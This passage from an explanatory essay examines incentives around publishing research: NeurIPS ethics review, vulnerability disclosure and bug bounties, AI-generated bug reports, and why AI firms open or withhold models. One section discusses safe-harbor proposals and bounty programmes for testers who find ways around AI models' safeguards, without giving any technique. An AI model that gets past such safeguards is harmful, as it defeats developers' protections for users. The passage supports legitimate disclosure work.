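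In the survey, 59 per cent of respondents agreed (20 per cent strongly and 39 per cent somewhat) that institutions should practise pre-publication review, described as a strong norm or policy of having serious, informed discussions about the ethics of publishing. The question did not cover whether reviewers should be able to stop a paper, so support for a review with that power may well be lower.

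Each respondent also rated how openly researchers should share three parts of a research project, chosen at random from seven. Eighty-four per cent said that researchers must always share a high-level description of the methods, but only 22 per cent said the same of the trained model. Opinions on code and training data fell in between, with most respondents wanting to encourage sharing rather than require it. Because of the random selection, no more than about 225 people rated each part on average.

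Researchers could publish a paper but withhold the trained model. They would probably lose little credit, since a description of the method and results can establish who was first. But a good description also helps rivals build their own version, as happened with GPT-2, so withholding the model mainly delays them.

Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between academic and industry researchers' views on what to share. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in universities and had published less influential work on average, so the results may apply less to the large laboratories. The survey also measured opinions about a general norm, and a researcher who supports review in principle may think differently when a rival is close and the reviewers want another month.

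### Impact statements and ethics review at NeurIPS

A few months after the survey, NeurIPS required every submission to its 2020 conference to include a statement of its potential broader impact, covering both benefits and harms. In the call for papers, which the forum post *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement* quotes, NeurIPS also warned that it might reject a submission on ethical grounds "regardless of scientific quality or contribution."

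The ordinary reviewers judged only the technical contribution. VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact and financial conflicts* explains that they could flag a paper for a second group with expertise in ethics and machine learning, which then had to approve it. The computer science blog Computational Complexity (2021) quotes the organisers' account of the results. Only papers with strong technical reviews went to the second group, so authors rejected at that stage probably lost a publication.

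| Year | What authors had to provide | Results of the ethics review |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Broader impact statement | 13 papers reviewed: 4 rejected, 7 accepted on conditions |
| 2021 | Checklist | 1 paper rejected, a small number accepted on conditions |
| 2022 | Checklist | 31 papers with confirmed problems: 2 minor, 25 serious, 4 severe enough for the ethics chairs to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance |

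*Examining Responsibility and Deliberation* (2022), a later study of the statements and reviews, says that NeurIPS could not reject a paper solely on ethical grounds until 2021. The call for papers and the organisers' figures contradict this, and Zhang and colleagues also count four such rejections in 2020. The organisers said that technical reviewers and senior organisers took part in the final assessment, which may explain the disagreement.

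The number of rejections is tiny for a conference that receives thousands of submissions, and it doesn't measure how many dangerous papers the review stopped, because many of the problems had little to do with misuse. In 2022, for example, NeurIPS reviewers often asked for better documentation of data, including whether people had consented to its collection. The requirement may also have led some authors to change a project or submit elsewhere, and the figures would not include those cases.

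Authors can write a required statement without thinking seriously. The Montreal institute supported the requirement but warned that it could become an "ethics stamp" that authors add to poorly conceived research after finishing it. Partnership on AI expected generic text because, for example, everyone who improves facial recognition can list the same worries about surveillance. It advised authors to cite existing discussions of such shared risks and concentrate on what their own paper makes newly possible. In its review of the 2021 conference, NeurIPS still listed insufficient reflection among the most common ethical problems.

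The incentives help to explain this. Suppose acceptance is worth 10 to an author, and a frank description of how criminals might use the work raises the chance of rejection on ethical grounds by two percentage points. Frankness then lowers the author's expected payoff by 0.2, while a bland statement does not reduce it. The loss is small, but nothing offsets it unless reviewers give credit for candour.

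In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist covering ethics, reproducibility and social impact, and encouraged authors to discuss ways of reducing any harm. The programme chairs described the accompanying review as "educational, not prohibitive". The 2025 conference kept the checklist and rejected papers that left it out. One question was about the safeguards authors had put in place before releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse. Ethics reviewers could not reject a paper, but the programme chairs could in extreme cases.

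### The Partnership on AI's six recommendations

Partnership on AI published its recommendations in May 2021, after two years of meetings with researchers. Some participants felt responsible for the effects of their work but did not know what to do about them, while others considered those effects outside their job. Only the last three recommendations directly change what a researcher gains or loses:

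| Recommendation | Who would act | Effect on the researcher's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Report the paper's contribution and motivation, its possible consequences and the computing power used | Researchers | None directly; takes time |
| 2. Make discussion of consequences a normal part of research | Researchers | None directly |
| 3. Review possible consequences earlier | Research leaders | None directly; makes it cheaper to change course |
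| 4. Commend researchers who identify possible harms | Research leaders | Adds recognition |
| 5. Include engagement with consequences in peer review | Journals and conferences | Affects the chance of acceptance |
| 6. Set up a separate review of risky papers | Journals and conferences | Can delay or prevent publication |

The fourth recommendation responds to fears that Partnership on AI describes. Researchers who draw attention to a risk may put off funders or clients, provoke a public backlash, or have a paper rejected on ethical grounds. A rival may also publish first while a review delays their paper. Praise from a manager would offset little of this unless it also counted towards promotion or future funding.

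The fifth recommendation would reward candour more directly. Reviewers would mark down a paper with a thin discussion of consequences, much as they would one that ignored earlier research, and would expect more from a major advance than from a small improvement. A separate review, proposed in the sixth recommendation, would decide whether the work was too dangerous to publish. This separation would let an author earn credit for describing a serious risk well. But the second group of reviewers would presumably read the same description, so a frank author could still be rejected. Partnership on AI has also raised the possibility of authors submitting a discussion of risks privately alongside the paper, which would avoid giving ideas to criminals but would not remove this problem.

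Publishers have their own reputations to protect. In 2020 a large group of researchers protested to Springer about a paper that claimed to predict criminality from photographs of faces. A university press release had announced that Springer would publish it, but Springer replied that it had only considered the paper for a conference series and had rejected it. A clear policy would have given Springer a rule to cite. Such a policy might also make editors reject unpopular papers more readily than dangerous ones, because a paper that offends people causes trouble at once, while misuse may never be traceable to a journal.

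Stricter rules could lead researchers to release some work without editors seeing it. Partnership on AI warns that researchers may avoid a review process that is too cumbersome, and recommends clearing low-risk work quickly so that reviewers can concentrate on the rest. AI companies can bypass conferences by releasing a model with a blog post or technical report on their own websites. They still value conference papers, partly because these help them recruit researchers, but a rejection harms them less than it harms a doctoral student. Partnership on AI also describes an early-career researcher who chooses an employer with no internal review because publishing everything is better for a career. If many make the same choice, the organisations that review their work most carefully will find it harder to hire.

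## How security researchers are rewarded for waiting

Journals and conferences mostly reward researchers for publishing, but in computer security, researchers can also earn credit for waiting. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, someone who finds a flaw in another party's software tells its maker privately and publishes once the flaw is fixed or a deadline passes. The finder still gets credit, and sometimes money, while users get a chance to protect themselves.

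### From private report to public notice

*Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions* presents two 2016 surveys run by a working group that the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) convened. It defines the practice as reporting a flaw to the maker or a coordinating body, then staying silent until a repair or some other protection exists, as long as the maker responds and there is no sign of anyone exploiting the flaw. Under this definition, a finder who publishes earlier should at least agree with the maker on what users can do in the meantime. The table shows the percentage of surveyed finders who expected each benefit.

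| Step | What happens | What the finder can gain |
|---|---|---|
| Private report | The finder sends the maker evidence of the flaw | Legal protection, if the maker has promised not to sue people who follow its rules |
| Acknowledgement | The maker confirms the report and investigates | Regular news of progress (70%) |
| Deadline | The finder or the maker sets a date for the repair | Assurance that the finding will come out |
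| Repair | The maker writes and distributes a patch | A chance to test the patch (57%) |
| Public notice | Finder and maker describe the flaw and the repair | Public credit (53%), sometimes a cash reward known as a bounty (15%) |

The deadline matters because a maker may otherwise have little reason to fix a flaw. A repair takes programmers away from features that sell, while customers bear most of the losses from a break-in. Suppose a repair costs the maker 10, and leaving a secret flaw open costs it only 2 in expected complaints and lost sales. The maker will leave the flaw alone. If publication would raise that loss to 30, because customers would learn that the product is unsafe and attackers would learn where to look, the maker will fix the flaw before the deadline. The finder's threat to publish is believable because publishing earns the finder credit.

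### Does publication speed up repairs?

The main evidence comes from *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010), which combined records from CERT, a centre that coordinates disclosures, and SecurityFocus, a security information service. Once a flaw was public, the chance that a maker would release a patch at any given moment rose nearly two and a half times. If the daily chance were 1 per cent while a flaw was secret, half of such flaws would have a patch after about ten weeks. At 2.5 per cent, that would fall to about four weeks. Makers also responded faster to severe flaws, and more slowly to flaws that CERT had not disclosed.

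*Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a post on the blog Shape of Code, made a simpler comparison that points the other way. It plotted data from 2001 to 2003 that Arora's team had made available, and found that public flaws went unpatched for longer than private ones. The blogger suspects that people tend to report the worst flaws privately and that makers repair those first. He then fitted a model to correct for severity and read it as showing that private flaws take about 35 per cent longer to patch. But if he coded his variables as he describes, the result he printed means that private flaws had a higher daily chance of repair, so the model doesn't support the usual view that disclosure speeds up patching.

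The finding therefore depends heavily on how well Arora and colleagues adjusted for differences between the flaws that became public and those that did not. Their data are also more than 20 years old, and they measured the effect of publication itself. A deadline pushes the maker to act before anyone publishes, so its effect could be larger or smaller than the one they measured.

Even a prompt patch protects only the people who install it. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes a study covering 15 months, in about nine of which attackers exploited flaws at a higher rate than defenders patched them. The study also found that the timing of exploit code, meaning code that takes advantage of a flaw, can shift the balance towards either side. A finder can therefore keep helping users after a flaw is made public by withholding exploit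 code while they update.

### What finders expect and what they fear

NTIA's working group surveyed 414 security researchers, about half of them in the United States and the rest in 50 other countries. When they found a flaw, 92 per cent usually reported it to the maker or a third party, 4 per cent disclosed it directly to the public and 4 per cent told nobody. The group had recruited people through the press, social media and personal contacts, and it expected the sample to favour those who already knew about disclosure, so the true share who report flaws to the maker or a third party was probably below 92 per cent.

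Few respondents expected money. One in five expected nothing, and 14 per cent preferred to stay anonymous. The working group suggested that bounty programmes may help finders more by giving them clear rules and someone to contact than by paying them. The answers do not fully support this, because the survey did not ask whether the prospect of payment had led anyone to examine a product.

Information is the easiest reward for makers to give, but they often failed to provide it. Ninety-five per cent of finders expected to be told when a flaw had been repaired, but only 58 per cent had been. More than a quarter had published a flaw because a maker missed a deadline, and another 20 per cent had seriously considered it. Yet only 18 per cent of those who expected a timeline thought makers should keep to it whatever the circumstances.

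Fear of legal action was more common than the expectation of credit, and 60 per cent of respondents gave it as a reason for hesitating to report. Nextgov's *What Hackers Want More Than Cash When They Report Bugs* (2016) names two US laws that finders can violate: the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which penalises unauthorised access to computers. A careful finder who reports a flaw privately may even run a greater risk than one who posts it anonymously, because the company learns who found the flaw and how.

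A maker's promise not to sue can be worth more to a finder than a modest bounty. Suppose credit for reporting a flaw is worth 5 to the finder, a lawsuit would cost the finder 500, and the chance of one is 2 per cent. The expected legal cost is 10, so reporting leaves the finder 5 worse off. If the promise cuts the chance to 0.2 per cent, the expected cost falls to 1 and the finder comes out 4 ahead. A maker that never intended to sue gives up almost nothing by promising this. But the promise doesn't bind prosecutors or other companies whose systems the finder may have touched.

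### When a bounty pays for the wrong work

Rewards for finding flaws also tempt people to exaggerate them. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, an open-source data transfer program with billions of installations. In LWN's *Stenberg: The end of the curl bug-bounty program*, he complains of reporters who "twist whatever they find into something horribly bad" and argue at length for a critical rating but rarely help improve the program. A critical flaw brings more money and attention than a minor one, and the reporter loses little by exaggerating.

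AI made such claims much cheaper to produce. A finder who cares only about payment will submit a report if

p × B > c,

where p is the chance of payment, B is the bounty and c is the cost of preparing the report. Take a bounty of $1,000. If a report requires $300 worth of skilled work, it is worth submitting only when the chance of payment exceeds 30 per cent. If a language model can write one for $2, a chance above 0.2 per cent is enough, or one success in 500 attempts. Should the maintainers need an hour to check each report, they would spend 500 hours to find a single valid one. The figures are invented, but Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, describes the same imbalance: reports are easy to generate and take hours or days to assess.

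Curl tried several remedies before it stopped paying for bug reports. It asked reporters to declare any use of AI, but according to LWN they did so for three or four reports and then stopped admitting it. Bans failed because a banned user could open a new account the next day, and public shaming helped only somewhat. The bounty programme began in April 2019 and closed on 31 January 2026, as Stenberg (2026) announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*. The project's notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, blamed "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

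The bad reports then disappeared, but that doesn't prove the bounty had caused them. In Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, Stenberg said the main reason was better tools, and maintainers of other projects saw the same change. The number of reports kept growing without any payment. In 2025 curl received about one every 50 hours. By May 2026 Stenberg counted more than one a day and wrote that they were better than ever, in a post quoted in *The pressure* (Willison, 2026). Finders evidently didn't need curl's money to keep looking, though some may have wanted public credit or practice with new tools.

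Other programmes have cut back. On 1 October 2026 Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws under its bounty scheme for open-source software until at least early 2027. ITPro's *'This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions'* (2026) quotes Google's statement that automated submissions had risen sharply, "the vast majority of which are not valid". Google still accepts reports about the supply chain and pointed finders to a separate programme that rewards patches. Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program* reports that Intel has suspended a bounty that paid up to $100,000 a flaw, but has not confirmed that AI-generated reports were the cause.

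Google's complaint seems to contradict Stenberg, who wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that AI-assisted reports are now "typically accurate and correct". They could both be right, because a report can describe the code correctly and still be wrong about whether an attacker could use the fault. In Elektroniktidningen's *Nödrop*, Stenberg said that curl confirmed 15 to 16 per cent of reports as vulnerabilities and that another 30 per cent described ordinary bugs. A programme that pays only for vulnerabilities would have to reject about five in six reports like these.

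### When several people find the same flaw

Waiting protects users only while nobody else finds the flaw. If other people would find it independently once every 1,000 days on average, the chance that someone does so during a 30-day wait is 1 − e^(−0.03), or 3 per cent. If widely available AI tools raise the rate to once every ten days, the chance rises to 95 per cent. Willy Tarreau, who maintains the network software HAProxy, told Elektroniktidningen that he and his colleagues were giving up embargoes, the agreed periods of silence before publication. He called them "pointless for vulnerabilities found by widely available tools".

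After a weekend in October 2026 that began a run of about ten reports a day, Stenberg (2026) announced in *Daniel's week* that the curl project would handle flaws of low and medium severity in public from 26 October and keep only high and critical ones private. Only a small security team could work on private reports, so opening the minor ones lets more people help. It also lets attackers read about a minor flaw before curl has repaired it. That risk is reasonable if many attackers could find the flaw with the same tools, but the fact that other honest researchers found it doesn't show that criminals have found it too.

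Stenberg (2026) recounts in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that curl asked to join a scanning service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects. In early November, the service sent curl one email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. Anthropic rated one of the 45 as medium severity and the rest as low, and many came with suggested patches. Stenberg thought that other people with AI tools would probably have found the vulnerabilities anyway. Traditional bounties pay for finding vulnerabilities, but the scarce work is now fixing them, and a finder who supplies a working patch does part of that work.

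### Is a dangerous AI result like a software flaw?

OpenAI borrowed a term from computer security when it called its partial release of GPT-2 an experiment in responsible disclosure. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examine whether the comparison with computer security holds, and ask when publishing a result that people could misuse helps attackers more than defenders.

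How much attackers gain from publication depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone", and it varies with what the researcher releases. A new insight, for example, mainly helps capable groups that had narrowly missed it.

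Defenders also benefit only if they lacked the knowledge and can use it. In addition, publication has to bring more people to work on a solution, a good solution has to exist, and it has to reach everyone at a bearable cost. Software usually meets these conditions. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates spread it. Other weaknesses are much harder to repair:

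| Publication reveals | Available repair | How the repair spreads |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a program | A patch | Automatic updates, or one change to a website |
| A weakness in master-key locks | A different lock system | Owners replace locks building by building |
| How to make a virus that resists vaccination | Perhaps none | – |
| How to imitate someone's voice | Less trust in familiar voices | Everyone gives up a useful habit |

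In 2003 a computer security researcher published a weakness in master-keyed locks and acknowledged that there was no simple and complete remedy short of abandoning master keys. Locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. He had followed the custom of computer security, where publishing a weakness usually leads to a repair, but weaknesses in locks usually remain after they are published.

Shevlane and Dafoe think that misuse of AI more often resembles the lower rows of the table, because AI can do things that people have relied on only humans being able to do. Criminals once used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. The attack exploited the habit of recognising people by their voices, which no software company can patch. A detector might help, but using one could mean monitoring calls and wrongly flagging genuine speakers. Attackers can also adapt to it. The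 researchers who built Grover, a model that writes news articles, found that after a detector filtered the model's articles, the remaining ones were harder to detect.

In some cases the main defenders are large technology companies with many AI researchers. These companies are the most likely to have made the discovery already, so they learn less from a paper than a small group of fraudsters would. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing will harm security more than it helps in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They have no data on how large that fraction is, and they leave out benefits unrelated to security, such as economic growth and scientific progress, which could still justify release.

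They also reject a common defence of publishing, that another group will soon release the same result, and argue that researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This test is stricter than counting only the harm that one release adds, and it stops ten laboratories from each using the other nine as an excuse. But if only one researcher follows it, they may give up credit without preventing the result's release.

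### The case for giving defenders access

Rowan Zellers and his colleagues built the language model Grover to learn how propagandists might use such a model, and later released it in full. They argued that attackers could easily build their own, that defenders need to study the threat, and that secrecy provides poor security. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, first objected to OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 because he thought such models were not dangerous. When his own team published a model, he accepted that there were dangers but said they made open access more necessary, as in security research. Aaron Gokaslan, who had helped to replicate GPT-2, pointed out that people who find software vulnerabilities often wait only about a month before disclosing them.

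These arguments are strongest where access leads to a repair. Developers can patch many programs within a month, but convincing fake text has no such fix, as EFF had objected. Researchers who build detectors still need samples of machine-written text, and Shevlane and Dafoe accept that a developer could share models and tools within the scientific community without publishing them.

By 2026, AI was often exploiting software flaws, so the comparison with computer security is closer than it was for GPT-2. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed 79 flaws in its March update and 966 in September's, and that the increase began around the time the company started using Anthropic's Mythos model. The timing supports the claim that defenders can do a great deal with early access, though it doesn't prove that Mythos was responsible. Defenders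 did not need a public release to get that access. Microsoft used the model while it was restricted, Anthropic has offered access to open-source maintainers through Project Glasswing, and curl received its 45 findings without running any model itself.

However, repairs may not keep up with the discovery of flaws. TechRadar also describes a test by the security company 1Password in which 49.3 per cent of AI-written patches left at least one way to exploit the flaw. If flaws become easy to find but sound repairs still need scarce experts, wider access to the tools could help attackers first, even though every flaw can in principle be repaired.

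### Reporting flaws in AI models

People who look for flaws in AI models, such as ways to get a model to ignore its safeguards, face some extra obstacles. A developer can sue a tester for breaking its terms of use, or simply end the research by closing the tester's account. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers promise to do neither to people who test models in good faith and follow disclosure rules. The promise resembles the one that software makers give to finders, but it also protects the tester's account.

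*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a follow-up by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), proposed the rest of the system: a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that cover more than conventional security bugs, and a way to send a report to every developer it concerns. The last matters because a method that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others. A tester who tells only one company leaves the users of other models exposed, and may publish the method before those models' developers have had time to fix the flaw.

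Repairing an AI model also differs from patching software. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can add a filter for all users at once, which is easier than distributing a patch. But the developer often cannot be sure that the filter stops every variation of the problem, so it may disagree with the finder about whether the flaw is fixed. If the weights are already public, the developer can release a better version but cannot make anyone stop using the old one. A deadline puts pressure on the developer in both cases, but it can lead to a repair that reaches everyone only if the model runs on the developer's servers.

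OpenAI and Anthropic have both paid outside testers for finding ways around their models' safeguards. Some of these programmes vetted applicants and required confidentiality. Such terms suit findings that would help people misuse a model, but they also let the developer decide whether the public ever learns of the flaw. The tester gets money and permission to test but may have to give up public credit. Without a publication date, the developer can delay the repair with few consequences for itself.

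## What firms gain from publishing, opening models and keeping secrets

Scientists who join a company that restricts publishing give up credit in exchange for pay, as testers bound by confidentiality do. The extra pay they want is one cost of secrecy, so a firm can have a reason to publish even if it doesn't care about scientific progress.

### Scientists who accept less pay in order to publish

The economist Scott Stern studied this exchange in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004). He looked at postdoctoral biologists with several job offers and compared the offers each person received. Employers that let their researchers take part in science, for instance by publishing, tended to offer lower pay. This was also true when he excluded universities.

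The finding depends on comparing offers to the same person, because stronger candidates tend to get both more pay and more freedom. Suppose a weaker scientist has one offer of $80,000 with the right to publish and two of $90,000 without it. A stronger scientist has two offers of $120,000 with the right and one of $130,000 without it. Each would give up $10,000 to publish. But the average offer is about $107,000 with the right to publish and $103,000 without it, so someone comparing only the averages would see higher pay in the jobs that allow publishing.

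Individual scientists differ widely from the average. *The Price of Silence*, a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, asked about industry jobs that allow or restrict publishing. Some respondents would give up publishing for no extra pay, while others wanted a good deal more. Those who valued publications mainly for their careers asked for less than those who wanted to advance knowledge, presumably because money can more easily replace a career benefit. More able and better-trained scientists asked for more, so a firm that restricts publishing has to pay the most extra to the people it most wants to hire.

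Both studies concern life scientists, and AI researchers may differ, especially if they own shares in their employer. Suppose a paper would add $20,000 to a researcher's later earnings but cost the firm $5 million by helping its competitors. A researcher who owns 0.1 per cent of the firm would lose $5,000 on the shares but still gain by publishing. One who owns 1 per cent would lose $50,000 and would rather keep the work secret. The gain and loss are equal for a researcher who owns 0.4 per cent.

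AI firms' disclosures seem to reflect their researchers' interests as well as their own. *Publication decisions for large language models* (2022) examined nine models similar to OpenAI's GPT-3. The developers almost always published the model's design and its hyperparameters, the settings that govern training. Five of the nine withheld the training code, and only one released its full dataset. The paper suggests that researchers prefer to join laboratories that publish designs and hyperparameters, because they gain prestige from work that others can understand and reproduce. Code and data do less for a researcher's reputation and may be worth more to a competitor.

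### Why a firm gives its work away

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) describes several ways a firm can profit from research that anyone may copy. Doing original work keeps its staff able to understand and use other people's discoveries, an ability economists call absorptive capacity. Copying takes time, so the firm has a head start even after it publishes. It may also own something that becomes more valuable when others use the idea. A software company, for example, can give away a program and sell technical support for it.

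The chip maker NVIDIA published the code for Megatron, its software for training language models, but withheld the trained model. The code helps people train models on NVIDIA's chips, while the trained model would have saved some of them from training their own. Meta, the start-up AI21 Labs and the volunteer group EleutherAI later used versions of the code, so NVIDIA helped set a common standard that suited its hardware. Aaron Gokaslan, who had helped replicate GPT-2, said that a high school student with this code and enough money could train such a model.

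Other firms have given away computing power. CoreWeave, which was starting a cloud computing business, let EleutherAI train a 20-billion-parameter model on its machines for free. In return, CoreWeave had its hardware tested and learned what customers training large models would need. EleutherAI could then publish the weights of a model it could not otherwise have afforded to train. AI21 Labs, which sells access to its models, kept the weights of its largest model private but let anyone try it for free, which brought in customers and showed the company how people used it.

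Publishing can also attract investment. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, lists investment and recruitment among the commercial reasons for AI laboratories to share their findings. Investors cannot easily judge a laboratory's private claims, but a published result gives them something other experts have examined.

A free product can also weaken a competitor that sells something similar, and the firm giving it away loses little if it earns its money elsewhere. Suppose a chip maker and a company that sells access to its models have each built the same model. Publishing the weights would bring either firm 15 through wider use of its technology, but would cost the model seller 40 in lost sales. Either release would also do others a net harm of 60, and each firm counts a tenth of that harm in its decision. The chip maker's result is 15 − 6 =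 9, so it publishes. The model seller's is 15 − 40 − 6 = −31, so it withholds, even though release would be equally harmful to others in both cases.

### Bostrom on openness and the race to advanced AI

Bostrom asked whether openness is good for the world as well as for the firm. By openness he mostly meant promptly releasing source code and publishing algorithms and scientific ideas, but he also considered openness about safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He divided the question into whether openness speeds up AI development and whether faster development is desirable.

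In the short term, sharing existing work lets more people use it at little extra cost. In the long term, it may reduce investment, because firms earn less from ideas they cannot keep to themselves. Openness also saves money, since researchers duplicate less of each other's work and spend less time negotiating over patents. Bostrom therefore concluded that a general rule requiring openness would have an ambiguous effect. He thought that one developer choosing to be more open would probably speed up progress, because that choice would not reduce everyone else's incentive to invest. This is also uncertain, since he cites an economic model in which free innovations crowd out so much commercial research that growth falls.

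Bostrom expected faster progress to bring large benefits in the short and medium term. He worried mainly about the period around the arrival of advanced AI. If competitors know each other's methods, the race between them is likely to be closer, and the leader has less time to spend on safety without losing its lead. In the worst case, a developer could win only by skipping every safety measure that causes a delay or limits performance.

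Publishing can reduce the time a laboratory has for testing. For example, a laboratory that needs six months to test a system properly can do so and still finish first if it has a ten-month lead. If its published methods help a rival cut that lead to two months, it must limit testing to two months to finish first. The laboratory may still publish because it gains credit and recruits at once, while the pressure to shorten testing comes later and affects every laboratory in the race.

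General secrecy could leave a small group with most of the benefits of AI, and Bostrom did not recommend it. He favoured openness about safety techniques and goals, including arrangements that let outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans. He was more doubtful about releasing source code and science, and possibly about disclosing capabilities. This distinction is hard to apply when the same research improves both safety and usefulness, as some methods for supervising a model do.

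### Safety and competition as reasons for the same secret

*Publication decisions for large language models* lists several reasons for firms to withhold research: protecting a technical lead, protecting commercial property, attracting less attention from regulators, and avoiding both the harm and the bad publicity that misuse would bring. Only the concern about harm is for other people. The self-interested reasons favour withholding too, which is why Crootof's pretext problem is hard to resolve.

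In the example above, the model seller would withhold even if release benefited others. If release did a net benefit of 60 instead of net harm, the seller's result would be 15 − 40 + 6 = −19. In the case where release does net harm, the seller could honestly say it was worried about safety, although the worry did not affect its decision.

In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training data and training method because of "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. It planned to give more detail to third parties who could advise it on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of disclosure. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to matter more later.

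Four years earlier, OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 over concerns about misuse but published its design. With GPT-4, it sold access to the model but kept the design secret. Hosted access lets a company earn money from a model and block some misuse of it. Keeping the design secret mainly slows other developers, which protects sales, and it may also reduce the kind of racing that worried Bostrom. Either a purely commercial motive or a mix of commercial and safety motives would explain both choices.

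Google DeepMind's case is similar. Wasil and colleagues recount that its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, suggested to TIME that the industry might have to stop publishing openly and urged care with powerful technology. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had tightened its reviews and was delaying some papers on generative AI to protect its competitive position. The newspaper's sources were largely current and former researchers, who knew the process but whose careers depended on publishing. Hassabis's concern may have been sincere, but the policy could also have served the company's commercial interest.

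A firm's motive is easier to judge when safety and profit favour different choices. Iulia Turc, a former Google software engineer, said that ethical concerns were the main reason Google had not released its LaMDA model by 2022. She acknowledged that this could sound like public relations, but said Google was very sceptical of generative models even in its internal products. Keeping a model out of internal products does not hide it from competitors, so that caution supports her account. However, Google may also have feared embarrassing errors.

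Anthropic has given a different reason for secrecy. Wasil and colleagues cite its 2023 statement that it rarely published research on making models more capable because it wanted to avoid speeding up AI progress. Its researchers get less credit under that policy, but the policy also keeps useful methods from competitors.

Firms keep some information private even though disclosing it would do little to help people misuse a model. Stanford CRFM, a university centre that scores AI companies on disclosure, gives OpenAI zero in its *OpenAI Transparency Report* for explaining how it acquires training data. OpenAI names broad categories, such as public internet data and information from partners and users. More detail could help competitors or people considering a copyright claim, and OpenAI seems more likely to be withholding it for one of those reasons than to prevent misuse.

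### Open weights as a business strategy

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained the company's approach in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (July 2024), published as Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1. He did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed system, as its phone apps depend on Apple. He hoped that outside developers would build tools around Llama and make it a standard. He also pointed out that Meta's business, unlike OpenAI's, did not rely on selling access to models, so releasing one for free would not reduce its revenue.

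Zuckerberg argued that open models would be safer because more people could inspect them, and that large institutions with more computing power could hold off small groups of attackers. He doubted that closing models would keep them from China, because its spies could steal the weights. Wide inspection can find faults, but copies that people have already downloaded will still have them. The argument about computing power applies better to attacks that defenders can counter with better AI, such as some attacks on software, than to biological weapons.

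Meta's approach has since changed. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it opened as models became more powerful. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model. In August it released Muse Glimmer with open weights, so outside developers could still build on a Meta model. Zuckerberg had already given a safety reason for closing some models, but a firm that hoped to earn money directly from its models would have made the same change.

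DeepSeek, a Chinese company, has been more open. In January 2025 it published the weights of its R1 reasoning model under a permissive licence, with a paper explaining how it trained the model. It also sold hosted access at low prices. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that a lead protected by secrecy is temporary, and that the company loses little by publishing but gains respect and attracts talented people. That reasoning makes sense for a challenger, which has few customers to lose and needs researchers and developers to notice it.

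The French company Mistral decided which models to give away based on their commercial value. It gave away its first model in September 2023, which made the new company known to developers within days and served partly as advertising for a stronger, paid model. Mistral released that model, Mistral Large, in February 2024, keeping the weights private and selling access through its own service and Microsoft's.

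| Firm | What it opened | What it sold or kept | Main likely gain | Risks it discussed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2024 | Llama 3.1 weights | Advertising, its main business | A standard it did not have to rent from a competitor | Accidental harm, deliberate misuse, theft by foreign states |
| DeepSeek, 2025 | R1 weights and training method | Hosted access | Worldwide attention, recruits and users | Little at first; a later journal version covered attempts to defeat safeguards and retraining that removes them |
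| Mistral, 2023–24 | Its first, small model | Access to Mistral Large | Recognition among developers | The first model's lack of any moderation mechanism |

These firms gained more when more people used their models, so each had a reason to make its model easy to adopt, even for people a vetting process would have rejected. How much a firm wrote about risk is a poor guide to how much it weighed that risk. Meta wrote about risk at length but had strong commercial reasons to release its model, and a company that wrote little may simply have considered its small model harmless.

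### How news of GPT-3 spread its capability

A result can help competitors even when the firm keeps its weights and code private, because knowing that something works can be valuable. Attention to GPT-3 surged only some time after the May 2020 paper, when people with access to the hosted model began posting demonstrations on Twitter.

In *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, Cottier (2022) estimated that knowledge of GPT-3 brought forward similar work at DeepMind and Google by six months. He was very unsure of the figure and gave a 90 per cent range of one to 18 months. DeepMind finished training Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, in December 2020. If his estimate applies to Gopher, DeepMind would otherwise have finished it around June 2021, with a range of January 2021 to June 2022.

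His first piece of evidence is that GPT-3 came as a surprise. He made three estimates of when experts would have expected such a model and gave each a weight:

| Basis of the estimate | Expected after the actual date | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Average trend in computing power used for training | 25 months | 30% |
| The same trend, allowing for unusually large projects | 2 months | 50% |
| A comment from one researcher who had trained large models | 12 months | 20% |

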